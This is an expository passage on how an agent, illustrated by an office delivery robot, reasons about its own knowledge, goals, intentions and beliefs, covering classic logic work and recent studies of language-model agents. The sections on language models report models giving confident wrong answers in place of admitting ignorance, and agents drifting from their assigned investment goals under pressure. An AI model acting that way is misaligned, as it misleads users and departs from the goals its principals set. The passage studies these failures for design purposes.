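If a program uses one term for both a telephone number and the concept of that number, the ordinary rule of logic that equal things can replace each other leads it to an error. Suppose the robot records its ignorance of Mike's number as *¬Knows(I, telephone(mike))*, and the number is 555-0117. Replacing the term by its value gives *¬Knows(I, "555-0117")*, which, as McCarthy pointed out, makes no sense, because the robot is ignorant of the connection between the digits and Mike, not of the digits themselves.

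The mistake can also produce meaningful but false sentences. If Mike and Mary share a telephone, anyone who dials Mike's number also dials Mary's. But Pat might know Mike's number without knowing how to reach Mary. A robot that assumed Pat must also know Mary's number would ask Pat for it and not get it.

McCarthy's solution was to make concepts objects in their own right, with their own terms. He wrote *telephone(mike)* for the number and *Telephone(Mike)*, with capitals, for the concept. The robot can then hold all three of these sentences without contradiction:

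*telephone(mike) = telephone(mary)*

*knows(pat, Telephone(Mike))*

*¬knows(pat, Telephone(Mary))*

Although the numbers are equal, the concepts differ, so the robot cannot replace one concept with the other. To infer that Pat knows Mary's number, the robot would also need to know that Pat knows the two numbers are the same.

Schubert found a similar problem with "I know". Suppose a robot believes that Bill's number is the easiest phone number, but doesn't know which number that is. A simple test for knowing Bill's number would be whether there is some *x* such that the robot knows that Bill's number is *x*. The robot passes with "the easiest phone number" as *x*, but still can't dial the number. Schubert therefore requires *x* to be an actual string of digits. He would treat sums the same way, since "123 + 321" is a true but useless answer to "What is 123 + 321?"

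McCarthy gave a similar condition, under which an agent knows the value of a concept if it knows that the concept equals some constant. A constant here is an expression that people would accept as an answer, and which expressions qualify depends on what the agent has to do. The delivery robot can dial "555-0117" but not "the number on the card by Mike's door", so its test for knowing the number should require digits. The description is still worth keeping because the robot can use it to find the digits.

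### Quick checks and ideal reasoners

Looking for models is a lot of work for a question that comes up before every call. A crude alternative, which Moore noted that planning programs often used, is to try to prove a sentence and treat it as false if the attempt fails. The attempt may never end, and the method confuses not knowing that a sentence is true with knowing that it is false. A robot that can't prove that the east lift is out of order may be entitled to say that it doesn't know of a fault, but not that the lift works.

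Schubert's ASK procedure avoids the endless search by using only a limited amount of inference to look for an answer, so it always finishes quickly. The robot counts as knowing exactly those sentences for which ASK returns yes, though it may be able to work out others. Asked whether 76,543 is prime, Schubert's imagined robot says that it doesn't immediately know, thinks, and then says that the number is prime.

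This also explains why ASK doesn't run into Gödel's theorem. "I don't know Mike's number" now means that a particular program has just run and returned no, not that the number doesn't follow from the robot's beliefs. The robot can observe the program's result.

Morbini and Schubert (2006), in *Towards Realistic Autocognitive Inference*, advise against a simple time limit on ASK, partly because it would make it harder to reason about what other agents know. They would rather restrict the kinds of inference ASK may use, for example to chaining simple rules and consulting fast specialised routines for matters such as time. Their version, which they describe as still "rough-and-ready", alternates between searching for a sentence and searching for its negation, so it can't report both as known. It also gives each half of an "and" question the full effort it would get as a separate question.

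The risk with ASK is that it may return no when the answer was within reach. A robot that has Mary's number and the rule about swapped digits might go off to consult the directory when a moment's thought would have done. This mistake is usually cheap, but the robot still has to decide what to do after a no. Morbini and Schubert suggest that it try to sketch a plan for working out the answer and give up if no plan comes to mind. In their example, someone wonders whether Bill Clinton is sitting down. People's posture changes unpredictably, so there is normally no point in thinking about it without a fresh report. But if a mischievous mathematician at the same event has just said that Clinton is sitting if and only if the square root of 123,454,321 is a whole number containing a 1, thinking will settle it. (The root is 11,111, so he is sitting.)

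Moore's autoepistemic logic, by contrast, describes an ideal reasoner. It adds an operator *L*, where *LP* means "I believe *P*" and is true exactly when *P* is among the agent's beliefs. Moore's example is his reason for believing that he has no older brother. Nobody told him so, but he believes that he would know if he had one, and he doesn't know of one. If *P* is "I have an older brother", he believes *P → LP*, observes *¬LP* and concludes *¬P*.

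Moore distinguished this from a default inference, such as concluding that he is probably an eldest son because most graduates of his university are. A default inference is tentative even if all its premises are true. The brother argument is valid, so its conclusion can be false only if a premise is false.

The agent in this logic believes everything that its premises justify, which takes unlimited time and memory. Moore acknowledged that no finite agent does this, and offered the logic as a standard that agents should approach as their resources grow. Morbini and Schubert object that the logic makes it no easier to establish "I don't know", whereas people can tell almost instantly whether they know something. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* describes a program that solved the brother problem in real time. Such a program can inspect the beliefs it held one step earlier and see that having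 a brother was not among them. This establishes only that it did not know of a brother at that step, and it may learn of one at the next.

*All I Know* (Levesque, 1987) added a way to say that a sentence is *all* the agent knows. In an example from *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing* (Lakemeyer, 2013), if all someone knows is that George's father is a teacher, then they know that somebody is a teacher but not who. Without the word "all", we couldn't conclude that they don't know who, because they might also know the father's name.

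The agent can then work out what it doesn't know by ordinary logic, but it needs a complete statement of what it does know. For the delivery robot, that statement would be one sentence with 50,000 parts, and it would become false as soon as the robot learned anything new. McCarthy objected that the agent should be able to say "all I know about the value of *x* is …". That seems right, and the two models relied on this kind of limited statement. The robot needed to know that it had no other information about Mike's number, but its beliefs about the lifts didn't matter.

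The logic of awareness, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern presented in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988), comes closest to the vocabulary used here. It gives each agent a set of sentences that the agent is aware of. The agent implicitly believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible, but explicitly believes only the implicit beliefs that are also in its awareness set. So an agent can have Mike's number in storage without explicitly believing it. But the logic takes the awareness set as given, so a designer can't use it to decide what to put there. An agent can also lack an explicit belief for two reasons that call for different actions. If the robot has the number but hasn't thought of it, it should search its memory. If it has no information about the number, it should consult the directory.

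For an agent that has to act, ASK is the best of these for everyday use. The agent can search for two models when wrongly concluding "I can't work it out" would have serious consequences. The logics of Moore and Levesque are more useful for checking whether a design reaches the right conclusions than for running in the agent.

### "There were no phone calls while you were away"

Sometimes the robot needs to get from "I don't know of any" to "there weren't any". Suppose Mike comes back from lunch and asks the robot, which has been waiting by his desk, whether anybody phoned. The robot has no record of a call. Schubert warns that it would be extremely hazardous to answer no for that reason alone, because the robot may have been out of earshot. He has it reason from explicit beliefs about its own hearing and memory:

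1. If a phone rings while the robot is conscious and within earshot, the robot hears it.
2. The robot remembers such events for at least several days.
3. It was conscious and within earshot the whole time, according to its own log of where it was and when it was switched on.
4. It remembers no call.
5. So nobody phoned.

Morbini and Schubert ran a version of this on EPILOG, a reasoning program from Schubert's group, adding the condition that the robot's hearing was normal. The program answered "NO with probability 1" and listed its premises. They noted that the certainty was a simplification, since a phone can ring too softly and a memory can fail.

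Spelling out the premises also lets the robot give partial answers. If the log shows that it was in the mail room from 12:20 to 12:40, the robot can tell Mike that nobody phoned before or after that, but that it doesn't know whether anyone phoned during those twenty minutes. With the crude rule, it would have confidently answered no for the whole lunch hour. If Mike later finds a missed call, the robot can go back through the premises to find the false one.

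The conditions in such beliefs matter as much as the beliefs themselves. Morbini and Schubert asked how an agent could know that pigs have no wings. They gave EPILOG the belief that if a familiar kind of animal has a major body part, the program knows that the animal has it. Pigs are familiar and wings are a major part, so the program could conclude that pigs have none. It couldn't have concluded that thrips have no wings, because few people could describe these tiny insects, or that pigs have no appendix, because an appendix isn't a major part. A broader belief, such as "If any creature had wings, I would know", would be absurd for anyone who hasn't studied every creature.

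A program can draw false conclusions from these beliefs if it proves "if A, then B" in a common way, by assuming A and deriving B. Suppose the robot tries to prove "if someone phoned, I know about it" by assuming that someone phoned. The assumption is now in its memory, so when it checks whether it knows of a call, it finds one. It would then wrongly conclude that it knows about every call, including those it was too far away to hear. Morbini and Schubert avoid this by letting the program reason only from "I don't know of a call" to "there was no call".

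Several reasonable-looking beliefs of this kind can also contradict one another. Perlis gives an abstract example that can be applied to the building's lifts. Suppose someone tells the robot that one of the two lifts is out of order but not which. The robot doesn't know that the east lift is broken, nor that the west lift is. If it also believes "if the east lift were broken, I would know" and the same about the west lift, it will conclude that both are working, which contradicts what it was just told. The robot was right about what it didn't know, but wrong to believe that it would always know if a particular lift were broken.

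### Beliefs about coverage that are worth having

*Circumscriptive Ignorance* (Konolige, 1982) cites research by Collins showing that people have many ways of establishing that they don't know something, some of which involve reasoning about the limits of their memory and of their means of gathering information. A robot needs general sentences about the same limits. One such sentence, "I have no contractors' numbers", replaces millions of separate sentences about what the robot doesn't know.

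| Sentence | What it lets the robot decide | When it stops being true |
|---|---|---|
| If a phone rings within ten metres while my microphone works, I hear it | Whether silence means that nobody phoned | In a noisy corridor |
| I keep a record of every call I hear for seven days | Whether to trust an empty record | After seven days, or if the log fills up |
| I have the number of every employee who was in the directory at my last update | Whether a missing number means that the person is new | If an update was incomplete |
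| The directory lists all employees but no contractors | Whether looking there will help | If the company changes its policy |
| People move about from minute to minute | Whether to search memory for where Mike is now, or go and look | Hardly ever |

The sentence about the directory corresponds to another of Morbini and Schubert's examples, in which somebody who doesn't know whether thrips have wings can still be fairly confident that Wikipedia covers it. A robot that has found it doesn't know something would not know where to look next without beliefs about what its sources contain.

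These sentences can stay in main memory and enter awareness only when a question about knowledge comes up. Exceptions need more care. If the microphone fails, an alert should put that fact in awareness, and the robot should log when the fault began and ended. Otherwise, when the robot reasons next week about that afternoon, it will rely on the sentence about hearing phones, even though the sentence was false then.

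### How often language models guess

A language model has no equivalent of ASK for what it learned in training. That knowledge isn't stored as separate sentences that a program can search, and a model can produce seven plausible digits for Mike's number whether or not its training data included the right ones. A model that fails to recognise its ignorance usually gives a confident wrong answer.

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. The rate varies widely among leading models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gave it as 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum effort setting, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort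 and 4% for Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gave it as 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Greater ability doesn't reliably lower the rate. In the October results, Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the company's Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability, but also had a higher hallucination rate.

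A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%, so the rate should be read alongside the number of correct answers. Suppose one model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, while another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest. The first gives 12 wrong answers and the second about 7, but the first also gives twice as many right ones. The second may still be the better choice for an agent that can consult a directory, because it has a reason to look up the answer whenever it declines to guess.

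Part of the explanation for guessing lies in how developers score models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess can only help. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then expects

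*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)*

points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the model does best to answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

A score based only on right answers can miss a large difference in how often models answer wrongly, as OpenAI's own figures from 2025 show. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Of the questions each model did not answer correctly, o4-mini gave a wrong answer to about 99% and GPT-5-thinking-mini to 33%, which is the rate Artificial Analysis uses.

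Developers can also train a model to give a confidence level that matches its chance of being right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had models give a confidence *q* with each answer. The reward was one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, minus the square of the difference between *q* and that score. A wrong answer gets a reward of −0.81 if given with 90% confidence and −0.01 if given with 10% confidence. The model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. Ordinary training for correct answers made the models' confidence less accurate, while this method made it more accurate with no loss of correct answers. Designers still have to test a model's stated confidence, as they would any other report it makes about itself.

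If the language-model agent can look things up, the designer can use such a confidence to decide when it should. Suppose a wrong call loses 10 units, because it disturbs a stranger and delays the parcel, and consulting the directory loses 1. Dialling from memory has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − *p*), so the agent should consult the directory unless it is more than 90% sure of the number. A model's confidence about the extension of one employee in one building is unlikely to deserve that much trust. It is simpler and safer to have the calling tool reject any number that didn't come from the directory, so that the agent doesn't have to judge whether it knows the number.

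## Goals, intentions and available choices

The delivery robot needs Mike's number only because it intends to phone him. That intention, the goal behind it and the robot's other wants are also facts about the robot. The designer has to decide when the robot should have sentences about them in awareness.

### Why keep intentions apart from goals?

A want is a preference for some state or action. A goal is a state that the agent is working to bring about, and an intention is something it has settled on doing. The robot may go all day wanting a full battery without doing anything to get one. Its goal is for Mike to have the parcel, and it intends to take the west lift to reach him.

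These definitions are rough, but McCarthy advised against treating intentions as a kind of goal, at least at the start. He thought researchers should be "ontologically promiscuous", admitting more kinds of mental object than they may eventually need, because important differences might turn up and two kinds are easy to merge later. He also predicted that anyone who insisted on calling intentions goals would end up defining a special kind of goal that matched the ordinary idea of an intention.

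His examples support this. Someone who intends to drive through Pensacola, Florida, will think about visiting a friend there. The goal of reaching the destination wouldn't bring the friend to mind, because other routes don't pass through Pensacola. Intentions also come with conditions. In another example, he intends to walk home but will take a ride if someone offers one. Accepting the ride ends the intention to walk but not the goal of getting home. Similarly, if Mike opens his door before the delivery robot has phoned, the robot should drop the intention to phone and keep the goal of giving him the parcel.

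### Reading the goal stack

While the robot waits for the lift, its stack of subgoals might look like this, with the current step at the top:

1. Enter the west lift
2. Reach the third floor
3. Reach room 312
4. Give Mike the parcel

Suppose the mail room radios that Mike has cancelled the delivery. If the program only deletes the last item, the robot will still ride to the third floor and drive to room 312. This is where the robot needs to observe its stack as well as obey it, as McCarthy wanted. Some process has to read the stack and produce sentences such as

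*Goal(Reach(Floor3)) ∧ Purpose(Reach(Floor3), Give(Parcel, Mike))*

The robot can then infer that it no longer has a reason to go to the third floor. If it had only a list of goals without their purposes, it couldn't work out which of them depended on the parcel.

The robot needs to keep in awareness only its overall task and the top item of the stack, which guides what it is doing now. It can read the items in between when a change of plan makes them relevant.

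A robot that can read its goals can notice when two of them conflict. Suppose one person orders it to be at reception at eleven and another orders it to be in room 210 at the same time. A program that only follows its goal stack will carry out whichever order is on top and miss the other. If the robot is aware of both wants, and of the rule that it can't be in two places at once, it can ask in advance which order matters more. It is acceptable for a robot to have incompatible wants, as people do, but incompatible intentions are a design fault, because the robot has settled on doing two things when it can do only one.

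Another useful mental action is to postpone a goal. McCarthy's example is colouring a map of the United States with four colours so that no two neighbouring states match. California has only three neighbours, so at least one colour will always be left for it, and the program can leave it until last. With California set aside, Arizona has only three neighbours left and can wait too. The program can postpone every state in this way, then colour them in reverse order without undoing a choice.

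The same reasoning applies to the delivery robot if the building has four charging docks and three other robots. Wherever the others park, at least one dock will be free, so the robot can wait until it has finished its deliveries to choose a dock.

A postponed goal takes up no room in awareness, but something has to bring it back before the agent needs to act on it. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives the example of someone who decides to buy a book and leaves open whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. An agent can leave such a plan incomplete for a while, but must fill the gap before it is too late to carry out the plan. The robot therefore needs an alert that brings the choice of dock back into awareness, perhaps when it hands over its last parcel.

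### The intention to take the lift

An agent that can observe its intentions can use them to predict what it will do. McCarthy wrote the prediction as a default. In his example Pat intends to eat dinner at home, and the general formula is:

*¬Ab17(Pat, x, s) ∧ Intends(Pat, Does(Pat, x), s) → (∃s′ > s) Occurs(Does(Pat, x), s′)*

If Pat intends to do *x* and nothing is abnormal, then Pat does *x* in some later situation. *Ab17* stands for one particular way in which things can be abnormal, and the number only distinguishes it from others. (McCarthy's draft has *s* in place of the final *s′*, which looks like a slip.)

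If the delivery robot intends to take the west lift, it can conclude that it will soon be inside. It can then plan to fold its arm and estimate when it will reach Mike. If it learns that the lift is out of order, the situation is abnormal and it has to withdraw these conclusions. The formula doesn't specify when the act will happen or what counts as abnormal, so a designer has to define both.

Keeping to an intention also makes some possibilities irrelevant. Once the robot intends to take the west lift, it has no reason to keep comparing that lift with the ramp. Bratman and colleagues built a design for agents around this idea to address the problem that thinking takes time and the world may change while the agent thinks. Settled plans reduce thinking by giving the agent a definite problem to solve, such as how to reach the lift, and by excluding options that conflict with them.

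In their design, a compatibility filter checks whether each new option fits the agent's existing plans. The agent considers the options that fit and ignores the rest, unless one meets a condition in the "filter override". In that case, the agent suspends the part of its plan that conflicts with the option and weighs the two against each other. It may still keep the plan.

Suppose the delivery robot is waiting for the west lift when one of these things happens:

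- Mary asks it to take a letter to room 305. The room is on the third floor, so the request passes the filter and the robot considers it.
- Someone in the basement wants it to collect a box immediately. This conflicts with taking the lift up, and no override applies, so the robot spends no time on it.
- Mike walks past. Giving him the parcel here conflicts with taking it upstairs, but "the recipient is here" is one of the override conditions. The robot reconsiders, hands over the parcel and drops the rest of the plan.
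- The lift's display shows that it is out of order. The robot can no longer carry out its intention but still has the goal, so it looks for another way up.

The filter has to be much quicker than full consideration, or it saves no time. Bratman and colleagues suggest checking only for simple conflicts, such as two actions that overlap in time and place. They accept that a quick filter will sometimes let through an option that conflicts with the plan, or block one that doesn't.

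Such a filter could run outside awareness, as a separate process that reads the robot's intentions from main memory and adds to awareness only the options that pass or trigger an override. The robot would then never have to think about the box in the basement. It should still keep its current intention in awareness, because it needs that sentence to draw conclusions such as when it will reach Mike.

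### How often to reconsider

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan because of a conflicting option, and bold when it carries on with the plan. Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computers and brings a replacement tube to fix a blank screen. If the contrast is merely turned down, Rosie should reconsider, since turning a knob is far cheaper than fitting a new tube. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, Rosie may spend so long weighing repair against replacement that the small saving isn't worth it. No rule for when to reconsider can get every case right, because making Rosie less likely to waste time in this way also makes Rosie more likely to miss a better option.

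The trade-off can be written as a simple rule. If reconsidering takes time *q*, has probability *p* of leading to a better plan, and the better plan saves time *g*, the agent should reconsider when

*pg > q*

Suppose the delivery robot needs ten seconds to compare the two lifts. On an ordinary trip, the comparison changes its plan one time in twenty and then saves 60 seconds. The expected saving is three seconds, so the robot should stay with the lift it chose. If six people are queuing at that lift, the chance of finding a better plan might be one in two. The expected saving is then 30 seconds, so the robot should reconsider. A long queue is a good override condition if the robot can detect one quickly.

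Bratman and colleagues add that an agent might adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless thinking and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. To do this, the agent would need to observe how its past decisions to reconsider turned out.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested bold and cautious agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulation in which an agent moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes that appear and disappear. They found that sticking to a plan could improve an agent's performance.

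In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to manage its fuel and could score more by matching tiles to holes. The experiment tested 14 levels of commitment at each of 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed stopped to consider every change it perceived.

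The most committed agent did better on average at every rate of change. Its advantage was modest, but statistically significant except in the slowest and fastest worlds. The advantage grew as the world changed faster, then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a slow world, the agent has plenty of time to think, so avoiding thought gains little. When the world changes faster, the agent loses more by thinking, but it also loses more by missing opportunities, because it can complete only a small share of the available tasks. In the fastest world, both agents did very badly.

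Bold agents don't always do better, however. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge compared a bold agent that never replanned before finishing its plan with a cautious one that replanned before every action. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps for each setting on a 20-by-20 grid. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent did better once the rate of change passed about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. When each plan took four steps to make, the cautious agent's performance suffered most because it planned so often. Reconsidering also took time in Pollack's experiment, which probably explains why commitment never became a disadvantage there.

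Schut and Wooldridge also built an agent that chose for itself when to reconsider. They treated thinking as one more action, with a benefit and a cost in time, and had the agent think whenever this seemed more valuable than the next step of its plan. In Tileworld they reduced the choice to a simple test. The agent continues towards its hole if

*d < D/n*

where *d* is the distance to the hole, *D* is the average distance to a square on the grid, and *n* is the estimated number of holes that have appeared since the agent last reconsidered. If *D* is 10 squares and two new holes have probably appeared, the agent continues only if its hole is less than 5 squares away.

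When planning took no time, this agent did better than both the others at every rate of change. When planning took four steps, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It became less committed as the world changed faster and as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge attribute the second effect to the world changing more while the agent plans.

The experimenters told the agent how often holes appeared, and that rate stayed fixed. A delivery robot would have to estimate such rates from experience, and they would differ between an empty corridor at night and the lobby at noon. But the test needs only three numbers. A process outside awareness could compute them and add "it is time to reconsider the route" to awareness when the test fails.

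### When a language-model agent loses its goal

A language-model agent often keeps its goal as text near the start of the context window rather than in a separate goal stack, and every step adds more text after it. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents keep to their goals. The agents managed a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, while emails and news reports pressed them to pursue profit instead. In other runs, profit was the assigned goal and the pressure favoured the other one.

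The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one without such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions.

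Drift was harder to prevent when the agent had to pursue a subgoal first. In this test, the agent had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the subgoal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch in 240 runs. The agents failed to sell shares they already had more often than they bought the wrong new ones. A conventional goal stack makes this return automatic, because removing a finished subgoal brings up the goal beneath it, but these agents had to notice for themselves that the subgoal was complete. A designer who makes a stack observable should therefore keep the program that acts on it.

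Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the subgoal phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most drift scores were much lower. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random text, drift rose with the number of responses. This suggests that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour, and that this matters more than distance from the goal statement. However, most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

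*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift when newer models were put under the same pressure for 30 steps. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. In the subgoal test, many models recognised that the goal had changed but did not fully act on it, putting new money into the right shares but leaving the old investments in place. After a long subgoal phase run by GPT-4o mini, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps.

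The models in both studies are no longer the strongest available, so the results for particular models will date. The gap between knowing a goal and acting on it matters more for design, because keeping a correct goal sentence in awareness may not be enough. The sentence should also be specific. GPT-5-mini, for example, pursued the profit goal consistently only when its instructions explicitly required it to use existing investments as well as new money. Similarly, a delivery robot that has finished recharging may need the goal sentence "leave the dock and resume the delivery", since "deliver the parcel" doesn't mention the dock.

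### Putting the goal back into the window

A common remedy is to restate the goal as the agent works. *Manus Context Engineering* describes how the agent Manus, whose typical task takes about 50 tool calls, writes a to-do list in a file and keeps rewriting it, which puts its objectives near the end of the context window. According to *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, the rewriting used about 30% of the tokens in early versions of Manus, and a separate planning agent works better.

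In *OneDayAgent* (2026), the surrounding software divides a long request into subtasks but keeps the original request as the aim that every subtask must serve. Later subtasks receive the accumulated results, but not the full record of how the agent got them. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a model that learned to manage a search agent's context. In successful runs, the model often kept a short message just after the user's request that listed the requirements, the constraints still to be met, the current leads and the candidates already rejected, although nobody had instructed it to record these things.

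The agent also needs to know how much of its task it has finished. In one training run described in *T1* (2026), 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because length limits were mismatched, so the agents kept only a fragment of their history. They repeated work they had already finished, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, used a second model to decide when the agent needed a reminder. At every step, this model updated a store of requirements, facts and failed attempts, then either added a short reminder to the agent's context or did nothing. In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records showed otherwise. The agent paid compensation based on the claim when it ran without the second model, but when the second model was present, it reminded the agent to rely on the records.

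With Claude Opus 4.6 supplying the reminders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of 85 command-line tasks, up from 37.6%. When Opus 4.6 supplied reminders to itself, it went from 43.5% to 45.9%, a difference of only two tasks. Wu and colleagues also compared different ways of helping Sonnet 4.5 with 278 customer-service tasks:

| What the agent received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No added memory | 55.0% |
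| The whole store at every step | 58.6% |
| Records retrieved by a general memory system | 60.8% |
| Guidance from the second model, which had no store | 60.8% |
| A reminder only when the second model chose to give one | 61.2% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |

Wu and colleagues argue for selective reminders, which scored slightly higher in an average that gave the three types of customer service equal weight. But the last two rows differ by a single task, so the experiment doesn't show that staying silent improves results. The fourth row suggests that much of the gain came from having a stronger model watch the agent's recent steps. Showing the agent everything helped less, which fits the evidence that extra text can interfere with its performance.

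Selective reminders didn't save much computation either, because the second model had to run at every step to decide whether to give one. Reminders tied to particular actions could use less. Useful reminders often came just before the agent changed something, such as a booking, so a designer could have the software restate the relevant requirement whenever the agent is about to make such a change, and restate the overall goal after every summary. This is another example of subawareness, and it doesn't need a second model.

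### Knowing what else it could do

The robot can do things it doesn't intend to do. If Mike is out, it can wait, leave the parcel at reception or bring it back later. McCarthy claimed that the ability to understand one's own choices "constitutes free will", and referred to a 1969 paper with Patrick Hayes for the details. In McCarthy's slides, a machine's choices are the actions open to it given the external constraints. Leaving the parcel at reception is one of the robot's choices only if reception is open, but it remains a choice even if the robot prefers to wait.

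So the robot has to keep "I will not do this" separate from "I cannot do this". If it intends to take the west lift, it can infer by default that it will not use the ramp. If it treated that prediction as a fixed fact, it would have no alternative to consider when an override occurred. To compare its choices, it has to set the prediction aside and work out what would follow from each. Someone who thinks free will requires more than this distinction can still accept that planning requires it.

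The robot should work out its available choices when a plan fails or when it has to decide whether to accept an order, so it doesn't need to keep them in working awareness. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a computer-using agent with a similar check. Before its first action, the agent examines the files and applications that the task mentions, without changing anything, and decides whether the task is feasible. It gives up only if it has evidence that the task can't be done. Requiring evidence is useful because an agent might otherwise conclude that it has no choices when it hasn't found them yet.

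### Hopes and fears

When the robot sets off, it can't control whether Mike will be in his office. McCarthy thought it would be useful to give robots mental qualities that people could appropriately call hopes. A person can keep a particular hope or fear for years while the state of their brain keeps changing, and he expected similarly lasting structures to be worth building into robots. He said in his slides that a machine should sometimes be aware that it hopes for something.

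For the delivery robot, a hope could be a sentence about an outcome that it wants, cannot bring about and isn't sure of:

*Hopes(I, InOffice(Mike))*

Keeping a hope in awareness could direct a robot's attention. If a robot delivering a parcel hopes to find Mike upstairs and hears someone mention that he has gone to lunch, it can recognize that the remark is relevant and phone him before going up. A fear could similarly direct its attention to an unwanted outcome. If the robot has to cross a courtyard and fears rain, it can look for a cover for the parcel before it leaves. A designer might define a fear simply as the opposite of a hope. McCarthy thought this was wrong for people, because their hopes and fears involve different hormones. He thought it was possible for robots, but did not conclude that designers should do it.

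A robot can leave most of its hopes in main memory until related news arrives, but it should become aware of a hope that might be distorting a decision. McCarthy gives the human example of noticing that you are rejecting a man's proposal unfairly because you dislike him. Similarly, a robot that hopes Mike is in might accept weak evidence that he is, such as a light under his door. If the robot is aware of this hope when it considers the evidence, it has a reason to phone before making the trip.

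## Beliefs, the reasons for them and the record of the past

A light under Mike's door is weak evidence that he is in. The robot can allow for that weakness only if it still knows, when it has to act, that it based its belief on the light. If it has kept only the sentence "Mike is in", it will trust that sentence as much as if Mike had answered the phone.

McCarthy expected most of a robot's important beliefs to be uncertain, because they come from nonmonotonic reasoning. He wanted the robot to view them critically, using beliefs about its beliefs to help revise them. In 1997 he added that each belief should probably have a pedigree, a record of the premises and steps that led to it, so that the robot can revise the belief when it revises one of those premises.

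Pedigrees are too bulky to keep in awareness. Suppose the robot derived each belief from three others, each of those from three more, and so on, going back three steps. If no two beliefs share a premise, each has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 ancestors. A robot with 20 sentences in awareness would have to add 780 more, and the number of possible sets of three premises would rise from 1,140 to about 85 million. Nearly all of the added sentences and combinations would be wasted, because the robot needs a belief's pedigree only when something casts doubt on the belief or somebody asks about it.

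### Withdrawing a belief about the lift

A truth maintenance system stores the reasons for an agent's beliefs outside the agent's working awareness and uses them automatically. Jon Doyle described an influential one in 1979. As de Kleer explains in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), such an agent also has a reasoner, which draws conclusions. The truth maintenance system records how the reasoner reached each conclusion and works out which ones the agent should currently believe.

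In Doyle's system, every belief is either "in", meaning the agent currently holds it, or "out". A justification for a belief names other beliefs that must be in and, sometimes, beliefs that must be out. Requiring some beliefs to be out allows nonmonotonic reasoning, since the agent can accept a sentence as long as it has no evidence against it.

Suppose the delivery robot believes that the west lift is working because the building's website lists it as in service. Its records might look like this:

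| Belief | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| A. The website lists the west lift as in service | The robot's reading of the page | |
| B. The website is up to date | | C |
| C. The website has stopped updating | No justification yet | |
| D. The west lift is working | A and B | |
| E. The robot will reach Mike by 10:15 | D | |
| F. Mike has room 312 | The directory entry | |

In the lobby the robot reads a notice saying that the website has not updated since Friday, which contradicts B. The system then works through the consequences:

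1. The reasoner adds the notice as a justification for C, so C comes in.
2. B required C to be out, so B goes out.
3. D has lost one of its premises and has no other justification, so it goes out, and E goes out with it.
4. A and F stay in. The website still lists the lift as in service, and the notice has no bearing on Mike's room.

The robot has stopped believing that the lift works, but it has not concluded that the lift is broken, a distinction de Kleer stresses. The sensible next step is to check the lift. If the robot had also ridden it ten minutes earlier, D could have a second justification and would stay in.

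The system keeps the justifications of beliefs that go out. If the notice turns out to be a month old, C goes out again and B, D and E return without any new reasoning. This saves work but can restore a belief that has expired. If the robot learns at 10:30 that the notice is old, it will again expect to reach Mike by 10:15, unless the designer made the current time a premise of E.

A belief also needs support that does not depend on the belief itself. Suppose the robot rides a lift that it takes to be the west lift and reports to the website that the west lift works, and the website then lists that lift as in service. If the robot later discovers that it was in the east lift, it must not keep believing that the west lift works because of the listing. Doyle's system rules out such circular support, provided that the records show where the website got its information.

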